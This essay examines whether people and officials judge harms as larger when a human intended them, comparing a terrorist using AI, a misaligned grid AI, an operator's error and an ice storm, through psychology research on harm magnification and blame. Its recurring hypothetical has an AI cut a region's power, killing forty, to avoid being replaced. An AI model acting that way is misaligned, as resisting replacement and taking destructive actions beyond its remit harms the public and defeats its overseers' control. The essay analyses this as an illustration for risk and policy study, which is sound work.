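# Intentional human culprits and the perceived severity of AI harms

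## What does it mean to call someone, or something, the culprit for an AI harm?

People call an agent the culprit for a harm when they believe it caused the harm, meant it or culpably allowed it, and deserves blame. People judge a harm partly by who caused it and why. The law separates murder from manslaughter although the victim dies in both cases, and after a disaster the public usually wants to know whose fault it was. AI complicates the search for a culprit because AI systems now carry out long tasks with little supervision. A serious harm may therefore come from a person who misuses such a system, or from the system itself acting in a way that nobody wanted. Do governments take a terrorist with an AI model more seriously than an AI system with harmful aims of its own, because the terrorist is someone to blame?

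### One power failure, four causes

Suppose that the electricity supply of a large region fails for three days in January. Forty people die and the failure costs two billion dollars. Those figures stay fixed, and only the cause changes:

- A terrorist directs an AI model to break into the grid's control system and shut it down.
- An AI system that the utility uses to run the grid shuts it down. Engineers were about to replace the system, which had come to aim at staying in service, and the blackout stops them.
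- A control-room operator misreads a load forecast and overloads a transmission line.
- An ice storm brings the lines down.

The terrorist's blackout is misuse, because a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. The utility's rogue system is a case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or chooses means that its developers and users did not want. The operator's error is an accident, because nobody intended a blackout or anything that required one. The storm is a natural hazard, with no agent behind it.

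The boundary between misuse and misalignment depends on who chose the goal and who chose the means, a distinction drawn in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). If a person tells a system to raise money by hacking bank accounts, the person has chosen both. If the person asks only for money and the system chooses hacking, the person's goal was innocent and the criminal means came from the system. In the most extreme case the system chooses the goal too, as the utility's AI does. A milder blackout story, in which a manager asks for lower costs and the system cuts them by switching off a district, would also count as misalignment.

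*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, distinguishes misuse, misalignment and mistakes by which actor, if any, has bad intent. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment, while a mistake has no adversary. In the paper's example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid doesn't know that a line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out, causing a power cut. An AI could therefore have caused the accident in the third story.

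Under their definition, a misaligned system causes harm "knowingly" whenever the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training, in a form that the system could in principle predict. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of the word. A loan-screening model that has picked up a bias against a minority qualifies, though few people would say that it meant any harm.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped guide, uses a different classification. It gives malicious use its own category but lists loss of control under malfunctions, which involve no villain, alongside unreliable answers. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and misalignment makes it more likely. The experts describe it as uncertain in likelihood and potentially extreme in severity, so classifying it as a malfunction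 doesn't imply that they think the danger is small. The classification does mean that well-informed people can describe the second blackout as either a hostile act or a breakdown.

Other catalogues of AI risk are just as mixed. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects risks from existing frameworks and codes each by who causes it and whether on purpose. It counts a harm as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so an AI can do harm intentionally under this rule. The 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. It attributes 42 per cent of the coded risks to AI systems and 38 per cent to people, and intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35 per cent. These figures count listed risks and do not measure how likely or severe the harms would be.

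### Five judgments about the same blackout

Someone who calls the terrorist's blackout "worse" than the storm's could be referring to the damage, its likelihood, the wrongness of the act, the cause, or the blame.

The damage is identical by construction, with forty deaths whoever or whatever cut the power. But perceived severity, meaning how much damage people think a harm did or would do, can vary.

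Likelihood is separate from severity but easy to mistake for it when looking at what governments do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of the two. Suppose an energy minister's advisers put the chance of such a storm at one in 20 each year, and the chance of such an attack at one in 200. If either would kill forty people, the expected toll is two deaths a year from storms and 0.2 from attacks. The minister could then spend ten times as much on ice storms as on cyberattacks while judging the two blackouts equally severe. By the same reasoning, heavy spending against terrorists may reflect only a belief that attacks are likely.

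Intent is also evidence about future harm. A terrorist who has blacked out one region may well try another, and an official who reacts strongly for that reason is raising their estimate of the risk of further harm, not judging this blackout to be more severe. But this reasoning does not clearly justify a stronger reaction to a terrorist than to a rogue AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that AI agents that share an underlying model may fail in the same way, so if the AI controlling one grid goes rogue, every other grid that runs the same model may be at risk.

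Wrongness is a property of an act, separate from the damage the act causes. A terrorist has done something very wrong even if the attack fails and causes no damage, while a storm does nothing wrong even when it causes a great deal.

Lawyers test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" a given factor. In the first story, many factors pass that test: the terrorist, the AI model, the company that released it, and perhaps the utility that left its control system exposed. Carro and Lagnado cite an old observation by the legal theorists Hart and Honoré that when people choose among factors to name a cause, they favour free and deliberate human acts over natural events. An agent's causal responsibility is the degree to which people judge that it brought about an outcome, and it can be high even when there is no blame. The operator, for example, certainly overloaded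 the line, but whether the operator deserves blame depends on whether a careful colleague would have read the forecast correctly.

Everyday language blurs these last two. In *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of psychological models, Guglielmo (2015) objects that "responsibility" has been used to mean causation alone, a duty (as in who is responsible for cleaning up) and blame. When a minister says an AI company is responsible for an outage, the minister may mean any of the three.

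### What a culprit needs

Guglielmo describes an influential list from the psychologist Shaver, in which responsibility for an event depends on whether the person caused it, knew its consequences, intended it, acted without coercion and understood that the act was wrong. Shaver was describing how people should judge responsibility, and they don't always judge it that way. A shorter list of requirements is enough for the four blackouts.

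| Requirement | Terrorist | Misaligned AI | Operator | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intention or negligence | Intention | Disputed | Negligence, if careless | No |
| Could have done otherwise | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Fit for punishment | Yes | Disputed | Yes, if negligent | No |

The terrorist meets every requirement without argument. The AI plainly meets only the first, and philosophers disagree about the rest.

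List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes treating an AI as an intentional agent when that is clearly the best explanation of what it does. A thermostat does not qualify, because engineers can explain it perfectly well without mentioning goals, but the utility's AI might. For List, the AI's aim of staying in service controlled its action if it would not have cut the power without that aim, and if with that aim it would also have cut the power in other, similar circumstances. Engineers could in principle check both conditions. List leaves open whether any current system qualifies.

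Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, takes the opposing side, arguing that a responsible agent must have commitments that it recognises as its own and mental states that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer showing 22°C is "about" the temperature only for the people who read it, and a wrong reading is a malfunction, not a mistake. Keshet thinks the same is true of language models. They compute probabilities for the next piece of text and draw from them at random, which is no more a choice than a dice roll is. On this view, responsibility stays with the designers, deployers, users and institutions.

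Keshet is right that randomness does not amount to choice, and List would agree, since List's free agent can be entirely predictable. They disagree about whether describing a system mechanically rules out describing it in terms of goals. List replies that human beings also consist of mindless parts. Keshet also describes models as learning only by predicting human text, which fits older systems better than recent ones, because developers now train models further by rewarding some of the models' own outputs. This further training makes the parrot comparison less apt, but it does not show that anything matters to the machine.

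Even if the AI meant to cut the power, it may not have meant to kill anyone. The terrorist wanted casualties, while the AI wanted to stay in service and the deaths were a side effect. This makes the two cases hard to compare, because they differ in both the kind of agent and its goal. A cleaner comparison would be between the AI and a human extortionist who cuts the power for ransom and is indifferent to the deaths.

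Some philosophers think that even people can be blamed without having had the capacity to do otherwise. Daniel Dennett's example was Martin Luther, who supposedly told the Church "Here I stand; I can do no other" and whom people still regard as responsible for that stand. List answers that Luther could have recanted, though only by abandoning his values. He also argues that a machine may follow fixed rules at the level of its circuits and still face real alternatives at the level where observers describe it as an agent, much as a person does whose neurons obey physics. If List is right, "it was only running its program" is a weaker excuse than it sounds. Judges excuse a sleepwalker because the act did not come from the person's choices, and that reason would not apply to the AI.

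An AI looks least like a culprit when it comes to punishment. A court can imprison a terrorist, and Shah and colleagues note that the threat of prison deters most people from such attacks. Engineers can shut an AI down or retrain it, but that resembles repair more than justice. Keshet regards all such measures as ways to constrain a system. List, who is far more generous to machines, still holds that moral responsibility requires not only free will but also a capacity for moral thought that most animals lack.

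*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) sorts this literature into accommodating and sceptical camps but joins neither, arguing that people confer moral standing within their own practices, whatever capacities the system has. That is contestable as a theory of responsibility, but it is the right approach to a question about perception. Keshet could be correct that no AI deserves blame while the public blames one anyway, and the public's view, or the minister's, would influence how large the harm appears.

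### The claim as a chain

The suspicion about governments breaks down into three premises and a conclusion:

1. People judge the same damage to be greater when they believe that someone intended it.
2. Officials, meaning the politicians, ministers, civil servants, regulators and judges who decide on or enforce policy, share this tendency.
3. Officials do not see a misaligned AI as intending harm.
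4. So the damage that a misaligned AI would do seems smaller to them than the same damage from a terrorist.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misalignment and misuse could both be catastrophic, and that many current techniques for making AI do what people want plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that obeys its users would also obey terrorists who used it. Officials who misjudge the relative size of the two harms may therefore promote work that increases the larger one, as well as spend too little on preventing it.

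Each link needs its own evidence. Psychologists call the first harm magnification and sometimes attribute it to a desire to blame. Testing it requires studies that hold the damage fixed, vary the intent, and ask people how much damage there was, not how wrong the act was. Testing the second requires studying officials. Their staff's damage estimates might protect them from magnifying harm, but pressure from voters who want someone punished might push them towards it. Speeches are weak evidence of what officials believe because politicians may repeat the public's feelings without sharing them.

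The third link could fail outright. If officials see a misaligned AI as an adversary, as DeepMind's researchers do, the first two imply that its harms will seem as severe to them as a terrorist's. Evidence that people blame an AI would not show that they see it as an adversary, because they may blame it for carelessness or out of frustration.

Even if all three premises hold, they support only a comparative conclusion. Officials might judge the severity of a blackout caused by a misaligned AI accurately and exaggerate the severity of one caused by a terrorist. The argument also assumes that people judge possible future harms the way they judge past ones. Someone who overestimates the death toll of yesterday's attack might not overestimate the toll of an attack ten years from now, and most decisions about AI policy concern forecasts. No single published study appears to have tested every step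 of the argument with officials.

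## Does the same harm seem larger when someone intended it?

In several experiments, people judged the same loss to be larger when they believed that someone had caused it on purpose. Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske, psychologists at Princeton University, described identical losses to different groups and changed the story of how the loss came about. Ames and Fiske (2013) named this the harm-magnification effect in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*. The first premise of the argument about officials relies heavily on that paper and a 2015 sequel.

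### A pay cut and a dry river

In the first experiment, 80 people read about a company that shared its profits with its staff. Its chief executive made a poor investment, and the employees lost part of their pay. Some readers learned that the investment was a mistake, while others learned that the chief executive had made it deliberately so that the employees would work harder for profits in future. The employees lost the same amount in both versions. Readers then rated the harm to the employees from 0 to 100. Those who read the deliberate version gave ratings 39 per cent higher, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

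This comparison isolates intent well because the same person makes the same investment in both versions. The harm ratings are harder to interpret. Everyone knew how much pay had been lost, but there is no correct score out of 100 for the effect on a family, so we can't tell from the ratings whether one group exaggerated the harm or the other played it down. Someone might also sincerely think that losing money to a scheme hurts more than losing it to bad luck.

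Ames and Fiske avoided this problem by asking for a sum with a correct answer. In the next experiment, 55 people read about a town with a crippling water shortage. They then saw the costs in quick succession on a screen, such as $80 to replace lost medical supplies and $600 for lost crops, and estimated the total, which was actually $2,862. People who did not think anyone had caused the shortage on purpose estimated $2,753 on average, about 4 per cent too low. People who had read that a man diverted the river on purpose estimated $5,120 on average, 79 per cent too high.

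Accounts of this experiment differ on what the more accurate group had read. Scientific American describes a man who diverted the river by accident. *Intent to Harm*, a press release from the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, quotes both researchers and describes a natural drought. *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), a blog post about the research, also describes a natural drought and adds that Ames and Fiske could not analyse blame in this scenario because nobody was responsible for the lack of rain. That explanation would make no sense if a careless man had diverted the river, so the drought is very probably right.

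The two groups in the water experiment differed in more than intent, because one story had a person in it and the other, about a drought, had only weather. The estimates might have been higher too if a man had diverted the river through carelessness. A stolen river is also stranger than a dry summer, and that alone might make the losses seem larger. The pay-cut experiment compares a deliberate culprit with one who blundered and measures the harm on a vague scale, while the water experiment compares a deliberate culprit with no culprit and uses an exact scale. The pay-cut experiment is the better guide to AI if people see a misaligned system as an agent that went wrong, and the water experiment is better if they see it as something more like the weather.

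Ames and Fiske also addressed two other explanations for the inflated totals. Participants might not have bothered to add carefully, so the researchers offered money for accuracy, and the gap remained. Participants might also have inflated the total because they were angry with the man and had no other way to express it. American law separates compensatory damages, which cover the victim's losses, from punitive damages, which punish the wrongdoer, so the researchers gave participants one space for the sum of the numbers they had just seen and another for any punitive damages. Participants still overestimated the sum.

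In *Making the Bad Seem Worse*, people who blamed the man greatly overestimated the harm, while those who blamed the rain were nearly right. If officials behave in the same way, they will judge the size of an unintended AI disaster about correctly and overestimate one caused by a terrorist. Because budgets are limited, this can still lead them to spend too little on the AI risk, but their mistake would be overestimating the terrorist's harm rather than failing to grasp how bad an AI disaster would be.

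### The wish to blame

Ames and Fiske think that people who hear of a deliberate wrong start building a case against the wrongdoer, and that a bigger loss strengthens that case. They call the wish to hold someone responsible blame motivation, and think it may lead people to overstate the damage. In some of their studies, the same person did harm either by accident or on purpose, and they asked participants how much they wanted to blame, condemn and punish that person. They combined the answers into one score and reported that it "fully mediated" the effect of intent on perceived harm.

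Mediation analysis splits an effect into a part that runs through some intermediate variable and a part that does not. Let *a* be the amount by which intent raises blame motivation. Let *b* be the extra harm that people perceive for each extra point of blame motivation, among those who read the same version of the story. Then:

total effect of intent = (*a* × *b*) + direct effect

Suppose, with invented figures, that intent raises harm ratings by 12 points and blame motivation by 4 points, and that each point of blame motivation goes with a harm rating 2.5 points higher. Blame motivation then accounts for 4 × 2.5 = 10 of the 12 points, leaving a direct effect of 2. Full mediation means that the direct effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This criterion is easy to meet in a small sample, since a study of 80 people can easily miss a modest direct effect.

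A bigger problem with *b* is that the experimenters did not control how much each participant wanted to blame. They chose who read which story, so they can say with some confidence that intent caused both the stronger wish to blame and the higher ratings. But the figure of 2.5 is a correlation, and it would be the same if seeing a larger loss made people want to blame more. It could also arise if sympathy for the employees raised both. A stronger test would change the wish to blame directly, for example by telling half the participants that the man who diverted the river was already in prison, then asking everyone to add up the damage. If blame motivation inflates the total, the participants told about the prison sentence should give a lower one.

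Ames and Fiske (2015), in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, addressed a different weakness. Psychologists had usually inferred the motivation to blame from how blameworthy people said a wrongdoer was, but someone can think that a thief deserves blame without feeling any urge to blame them. Scientists who work with animals cannot ask a rat how much it wants food, so they watch what it chooses and how long it keeps pressing a lever.

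Ames and Fiske adapted both ideas. In one experiment, participants read a story about either intentional or unintentional harm, then could blame, condemn and punish the person in the story or do other appealing tasks. Those who had read about intentional harm chose the blaming tasks more readily. Another experiment measured persistence by how much effort people put into blaming, how fast they went and how long they kept at it.

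These results make it unlikely that participants dispassionately noted the wrongdoer's guilt and did nothing more. They support the step from intent to a wish to blame, but they don't show that this wish then inflates people's estimates of the damage. The evidence for that second step is still the mediation analysis.

If the explanation is right, intent alone might not be enough to make a harm caused by AI seem larger. People might believe that a misaligned system meant to cause a blackout and still feel little urge to blame it, because there is nothing to punish. The pay-cut and water experiments cannot separate the effect of intent from the effect of having someone to punish, since a human wrongdoer supplies both.

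### Has anyone found the same thing again?

No independent laboratory appears to have published a direct replication of the 2013 experiments, successful or failed. Replication matters here because the finding comes from small samples of 80 and 55. The 2015 paper opens with a preliminary experiment on harm magnification that also rules out an alternative explanation of the earlier results, but it comes from the same two researchers.

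*The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (2020) comes closest to outside confirmation. Judges, attorneys and people without legal training rated how harmful a character's action was, from 1 to 9. They rated intentional cases as clearly more severe than accidental ones, even though the researchers had made the range of harms equivalent. Intent accounted for about half of the variation in ratings that the other factors in the analysis did not explain, a very large effect for this kind of study. But matching the range of harms is a looser control than using an identical loss in both cases. Asking how harmful an *action* was also invites people to think about how wicked it was, so some of the effect may reflect judgments of wrongness rather than harm.

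In *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, a study of prejudice, Black and White participants judged the harm done by an act of cultural appropriation. Harm ratings averaged 2.99 in a control condition, 4.49 (50% higher) when the person had bad intentions, and 2.32 (about 22% lower) when the person had good intentions. The water experiment gave no sign that good intentions reduce perceived harm. If they do reduce it for technology, people might underestimate the damage from an AI system when the company behind it plainly meant well. The comparison is limited, because much of the harm in cultural appropriation is the insult, which does depend on what someone meant.

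Intent can also change other beliefs about a harm. Scientific American reports an experiment by researchers at Harvard University and the University of Pennsylvania in which people read about Ann, a patient in a persistent vegetative state whose nurse cut off her food supply. Ann's condition was the same in both versions of the story, but readers who thought the nurse had acted on purpose credited Ann with more mental capacity than readers who thought the act was unintentional. This is another case in which a fact about the culprit changed people's view of the victim. The experiment did not measure damage, but its result is relevant because a victim who can feel more can suffer more.

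*Making the Bad Seem Worse* asks whether Americans are more prone to harm magnification than others. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) gives some reason to take the question seriously. It reviews evidence that the weight people put on a wrongdoer's state of mind varies with culture, time pressure, and the wrongdoer's relationship to the person judging. The review concerns wrongness, blame and punishment, so it doesn't show how much perceived damage varies, but it makes a single universal figure for harm magnification look unlikely.

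### Could intent simply be information?

People may be right to take intended harm more seriously. A terrorist is likely to strike again and, unlike an ice storm, can study which power lines the utility has reinforced and attack the others. The victims also have to live with knowing that somebody wanted them to suffer. On this view, intent is evidence about the size of the whole problem, and ignoring it would be a mistake.

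Other research on moral judgment supports the general idea. Kupfer et al. argue that people seek and use information about intentions when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. One benefit they list is future coordination, since it helps to know who can be trusted next time. Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011) found that a fairly harmless act can provoke a strong reaction when it reveals a lot about someone's character. In one of their studies, participants preferred to hire a more expensive chief executive when the cheaper candidate had asked for a frivolous perk. The perk cost little, but the request suggested what the candidate would be like to work with.

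This reading fits the pay-cut experiment well. A chief executive who cuts wages on purpose, to make people work harder in future, may well do it again. Readers who scored the harm higher could have been including the harm of future cuts, or of the betrayal. The reading also fits the ratings of cultural appropriation and the judges' and attorneys' ratings. It can explain why people in the 2015 experiments chose to blame and punish, since punishment is most useful against someone who might otherwise repeat the offence. Ames and Fiske connect the response to a need to predict and control other people's behaviour.

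The water experiment is much harder to explain this way, because participants were asked to add up a list of costs. Medical supplies that cost $80 to replace should add $80 to the total whether a man or the weather was responsible for the loss, and the list didn't include any harm the man might do later. Participants could address punishment separately, and in one version they had a financial incentive to get the sum right.

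Participants may have given higher estimates for sabotage because they expected it to cost more than drought, but a bias in how they saw the damage is the simpler explanation. The numbers went by quickly, so participants may have been partly guessing, and a sensible guesser combines a hazy memory with expectations about what such events usually cost. If each estimate was an even mix of the true total and the participant's prior expectation, people would need to expect about $2,640 of damage from a drought and about $7,380 from a diverted river to produce the averages that Ames and Fiske found. That is nearly three times as much for what the stories describe as the same shortage in the same kind of town. If participants remembered the numbers better than that, their expectations would have to be even further apart.

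So the case for harm magnification in the strict sense, as an error about the amount of damage, rests mainly on the water experiments. There are more ratings studies, but they fit the strict and informational readings equally well.

Even if the informational reading is correct, it does not excuse officials who take terrorists more seriously than misaligned AI. A capable misaligned system could also try again and look for a way round its operators' defences, though the harm would lack the insult of a deliberate human attack.

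### Forty per cent against a factor of ten

Ames and Fiske suggest that policymakers spend heavily on fighting murder and terrorism partly because intended harms seem larger. Whether this effect could also lead to heavy spending against AI misuse depends on how large it is compared with the effects of other differences between threats, above all their probability.

The energy minister expects 2 deaths a year from ice storms and 0.2 from attacks. If the minister overestimates the harm of an attack by 40 per cent, treating it as if it killed 56 people instead of 40, the expected toll from attacks rises to 0.28 deaths a year, and the toll from storms is still about seven times as high. The ratio between the two groups in the water experiment was larger, at 1.86, but even that would leave the toll from storms more than five times as high.

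The likelihood of loss of control is uncertain, so estimates of it can easily differ by as much as the tenfold gap between storms and attacks. If one adviser puts the yearly chance of a blackout caused by a misaligned AI at one in 100 and another puts it at one in 1,000, the minister's choice of adviser changes the expected toll tenfold. An inflation of 40 per cent would have to be compounded seven times to have as much influence. Nobody could therefore detect harm magnification from an official's priorities alone.

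The effect matters more when the probabilities are close. Suppose the chance of the blackout is one in 100 from a terrorist and one in 80 from a misaligned AI. The expected tolls are 0.4 and 0.5, so the AI deserves more attention. But if intent makes the terrorist's toll seem 40 per cent larger, it rises to 0.56 and the terrorist seems the greater threat. Now suppose the two threats are equal and the minister divides $100 million in proportion to how bad each one looks. The terrorist's share rises from $50 million to about $58 million. That would be a costly mistake, but AI would still get about $42 million, so it would not be neglected.

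The 40 per cent in this arithmetic is a difference between ratings, not an amount of damage, and it depends on where the scale begins. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores of 40 and 56 differ by 40 per cent. On a scale from 100 to 200, the same marks would be 140 and 156, a difference of 11 per cent. A one-point step may also mean more at one part of the scale than at another. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) reanalysed an earlier null result on intent with a model that assumed only that higher ratings meant more, not that the steps were equal, and the result became statistically significant.

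People also use dollar amounts loosely, although money looks like a firmer measure. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, asked people eligible for jury service to judge personal injury cases. They largely agreed about how outrageous the defendant's conduct was and how severe the punishment should be, but their dollar awards were far more erratic. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*, concluded that such dollar answers are better understood as expressions of an attitude. Most of this criticism does not apply to the water experiment, because its participants reported a sum rather than inventing one.

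It has its own problem of scale, though. Participants overshot a total of less than $3,000 by $2,258. If people overshoot by a fixed amount, the error on a two-billion-dollar blackout would be too small to notice. If they overshoot by a fixed proportion, it would be about $1.6 billion. Results from one list with one total can't show which is true, and this matters because officials deal with losses closer in size to the blackout's.

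Officials also deal mostly with events that have not happened. Ames and Fiske's participants judged a past loss, and in the water experiment they had just seen every item of it. A minister considering an attack in 2030 has no such list. That leaves more room for bias, since there are fewer facts to limit the estimate, but there is also no actual villain yet to be angry with. Burns, Caruso and Bartels (2011) found in three studies that people judge the same behaviour to be more intentional when it is in the future than in the past. A future attack might therefore seem more deliberate than a past one, and its damage might seem larger as a result. Nobody appears to have tested whether it does.

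## Why do people look for someone to blame?

Psychologists disagree about whether people reason their way to blame or start out wanting to blame. In the path model, people decide whom to blame from evidence about causes and intentions. In the culpable control model, an early wish to blame also influences how they read that evidence. According to dyadic theory, seeing suffering can be enough to make people suppose that somebody caused it. These accounts imply different reactions to a blackout caused by a misaligned AI, and under some of them people would see the AI or its maker as a villain.

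### One question after another

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, set out the path model as a sequence of questions:

1. Did something happen that violates a norm?
2. Did an agent cause it? If not, people may feel angry, sad or worried, but they blame nobody.
3. Did the agent do it intentionally?
4. If it was intentional, did the agent have good reasons? If it was unintentional, did the agent have a duty to prevent it, and the ability to do so?

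People can answer all four questions almost at once when a terrorist causes the blackout, just as nobody who hears about a school shooting wonders whether the killer had a good excuse. The operator's error was unintentional, so people go on to ask whether the operator had a duty to prevent the blackout and was able to, and only the ability is in doubt. After the ice storm, people stop at the second question unless someone asks whether the utility should have protected its lines.

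For the misaligned AI, the second question, whether it is eligible for blame, is the hard one. Malle and colleagues think the norm must apply to the agent because of its role, and the agent must be able to understand norms, remember them and adjust its behaviour to them. Moving by itself and responding to its surroundings is not enough. Infants fail this test, and a 12-year-old murderer passes it only in part. Many people might think an AI passes if it can recite the rules of grid management and usually follows them. They would then ask about its reasons and find that it cut the power to keep itself in service. Selfish goals typically increase blame, so the model predicts that people would blame the AI severely.

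People who decide that the AI is not eligible for blame can still look for a person or organization behind it to blame. When a dog bites a child in a park, people quickly look for the owner, who had a duty to stop the dog. In the blackout case, they might consider the utility that installed the AI or the company that trained it. Neither intended a blackout, so blame would depend on whether they could have foreseen and prevented one.

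To test the sequence, Guglielmo and Malle gave people bare descriptions of bad events and let them ask whatever they liked to work out who or what was to blame. People mostly asked about causes first, then about intention once they knew an agent was involved, then about reasons once they knew the act was intentional. In a second version, the researchers offered particular kinds of information, and people accepted the predicted kind fastest and most often, even with only two seconds to decide. This is good evidence about the order in which people want information, but not about whether they interpret it fairly.

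### Wrong, or to blame?

The damage an act causes hardly changes how wrong people think it was, but it does affect how much they blame the person who did it. The psychologist Fiery Cushman showed this in 2008 with stories such as one about Jenny, who is welding in a sculpture class. Cushman varied whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed the welding would do so, and whether it did. Guglielmo reports that judgments of both wrongness and blame depended on Jenny's beliefs and desires. People also blamed her more when her partner got burned, but the outcome hardly changed how wrong they thought her act was.

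People usually base blame more on intention than on outcome. In *Which Matters More*, Li, Xiao and Sun (2025) gave 623 people in China six everyday stories in which the harm was absent, accidental, attempted, or intended and achieved. A rise of one standard deviation in how intentional an act seemed went with a rise of 0.70 standard deviations in blame, compared with 0.26 for how bad the outcome seemed. An older pooled analysis by Robbennolt found an average correlation of only 0.17 between the severity of an outcome and blame, so severity accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in blame.

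The weight people give to intentions and outcomes may shift in a disaster. When Li and colleagues asked people to imagine themselves as the victim, outcomes mattered more than intentions. Among people judging as observers, intention also predicted blame less strongly when the outcome was severe. Both findings could apply to a blackout that kills forty people, because the outcome is severe and many of those judging it will be victims themselves, having spent three days in the cold.

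This could lead people to blame a system even when its state of mind is in dispute. On Cushman's account, someone who denies that the utility's AI has beliefs or desires should find nothing wrong in what it did, but could still blame it because of the deaths. However, Jenny is a person, so readers can always suspect her of carelessness. The finding applies to the AI only if people think software can be careless.

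### When the wish to blame comes first

The culpable control model starts from much the same evidence as the path model. *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) divides control into three links: whether the person chose the action, whether the action caused the outcome, and whether the person wanted and foresaw that outcome. Unlike the path model, the culpable control model also includes people's immediate reactions of liking or disgust to the event and everyone in it. Those reactions make people want to blame whoever provokes the worst feelings. They then exaggerate how much control that person had, accept weaker evidence against them, or look for evidence that supports the charge.

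In one of Alicke's experiments, a driver had an accident while speeding home. The road was slippery and something obscured a stop sign. Some readers learned that the driver was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and others that he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine. The readers who knew about the cocaine attributed more of the accident to the driver and less to the conditions.

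A later study looked at what evidence people seek. Participants read about a subway passenger who felt threatened by four teenagers asking for money and shot one of them dead. Some then learned that the teenagers were gang members with a history of robbery, others that they were star athletes collecting for their football team. Participants could read testimony from only three of four witnesses, two favouring the prosecution and two the defence, so they had to choose which side to hear more from. Of those told the teenagers were athletes, 75 per cent chose more prosecution testimony, compared with 40 per cent of those told they were gang members.

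Anger is one reason people favour human causes over natural ones. Another is that it is easier to imagine a driver slowing down than a rainstorm stopping. Alicke points to the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800 off New York, which soon led to unfounded rumours of a military conspiracy.

So after the ice storm, people angry about forty deaths might readily accept weak evidence that the utility had neglected its lines. Under the model, feelings matter most when evidence about control is weak or ambiguous. Evidence about what an AI wanted is usually both, so feelings would probably influence blame even more after the AI's blackout. People would likely blame whichever party they already dislike. The same fault could look like recklessness if the developer is unpopular, or bad luck if it is admired.

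### Bias or ordinary inference?

Critics of this model think most of its evidence shows people reasoning sensibly from what they know. Malle and colleagues suggest that readers may have inferred that a man hiding cocaine drives faster and pays less attention than a man hiding a present. The experiment did not measure these inferences, so it can't rule them out.

They also cite an experiment by Nadler and McDonnell about an explosion in a shed full of oxygen tanks, which killed a neighbourhood teenager. Depending on the version, the owner had stored the tanks for his medical supply business, for illegally giving oxygen to the football players he coached, or for a daughter with a respiratory disease. People blamed the coach more than the businessman, and the father less. A general desire to blame would not explain why they blamed the father less.

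Guglielmo, who helped devise the path model and so is not a neutral reviewer, reaches a similar view of four studies about a homeowner who shot a supposed intruder. In some versions of the story the dead man was a dangerous criminal, and in others he was the boyfriend of the homeowner's daughter. People blamed the homeowner more when he seemed more negligent, with an average correlation of 0.42. Once negligence was accounted for, the effect of the victim's identity averaged only 0.17 and was statistically significant in just one study. People seem to have blamed the homeowner more for killing the boyfriend mainly because they thought he should have checked who was there.

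Two further findings fit the critics' view. In four studies by Monroe and Malle, people who had already blamed someone lowered their blame after hearing mitigating facts as readily as others raised theirs after hearing damning ones. People who simply wanted to blame someone should have resisted the mitigating facts. In *Asymmetric morality*, Guglielmo and Malle (2019) found that students blamed people more for intending a misdeed than for merely thinking about it, but made no such distinction when praising good deeds. This suggests blame is sensitive to evidence about states of mind. The difference in blame was small, though, at 3.75 versus 3.45 on a scale that ran to 5. Many AI systems write out their reasoning, so a log showing that the utility's AI merely considered a shutdown might look nearly as damning as one showing that it planned a shutdown.

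Malle and colleagues apply the same criticism to blame motivation. Learning that a wrongdoer has been caught should partly satisfy a drive to blame, but in one of Ames and Fiske's experiments, people who learned this still judged the intentional harm to be greater. The result counts against a drive to blame as the explanation for the difference in perceived harm, but doesn't cast doubt on the difference itself. It also weakens one reason to think people would not magnify harm done by an AI, which is that there is nobody left to punish. However, this is only one experiment, and a court can still punish a wrongdoer who has been caught, so news of the capture may not have satisfied the drive to blame.

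Defenders of bias can point to the subway experiment, which is hard to explain as inference because what people learned about the victims gave them no obvious reason to want a one-sided set of witnesses. Alam and Gill (2026), in *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, define blame as a hostile attitude and object that treating it as a cool judgment leaves out the resentment that makes it blame. Yet they accept that people arrive at this hostility by considering intentions, reasons and justifications, so much of their disagreement with the path model is about what to call blame. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that judgments of blame and cause may influence each other repeatedly as people imagine how things could have gone differently.

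The critics have the stronger argument about most of the older experiments, but their case is less reassuring about AI. Malle and colleagues think harm magnification may be explained by people's expectation that intentional acts do more damage. That expectation could be sensible when judging other people, because everyone has a lifetime of experience with them. Nobody has comparable experience with misaligned AI, so the same expectation could be wrong there.

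Whether officials consider threats together or separately could also affect their judgments. In a study by Nadler, a wrongdoer's bad character increased blame when each participant read about one person, but not when participants read about both a good and a bad person who had caused the same outcome. Nadler took this to mean that people correct a bias once they notice it, while Malle and colleagues think the comparison helps people see that character was irrelevant. Either explanation suggests that a minister who considers the terrorist's blackout and the AI's blackout side by side would judge them more consistently than one who reads about them in separate briefings.

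### Supplying a missing agent

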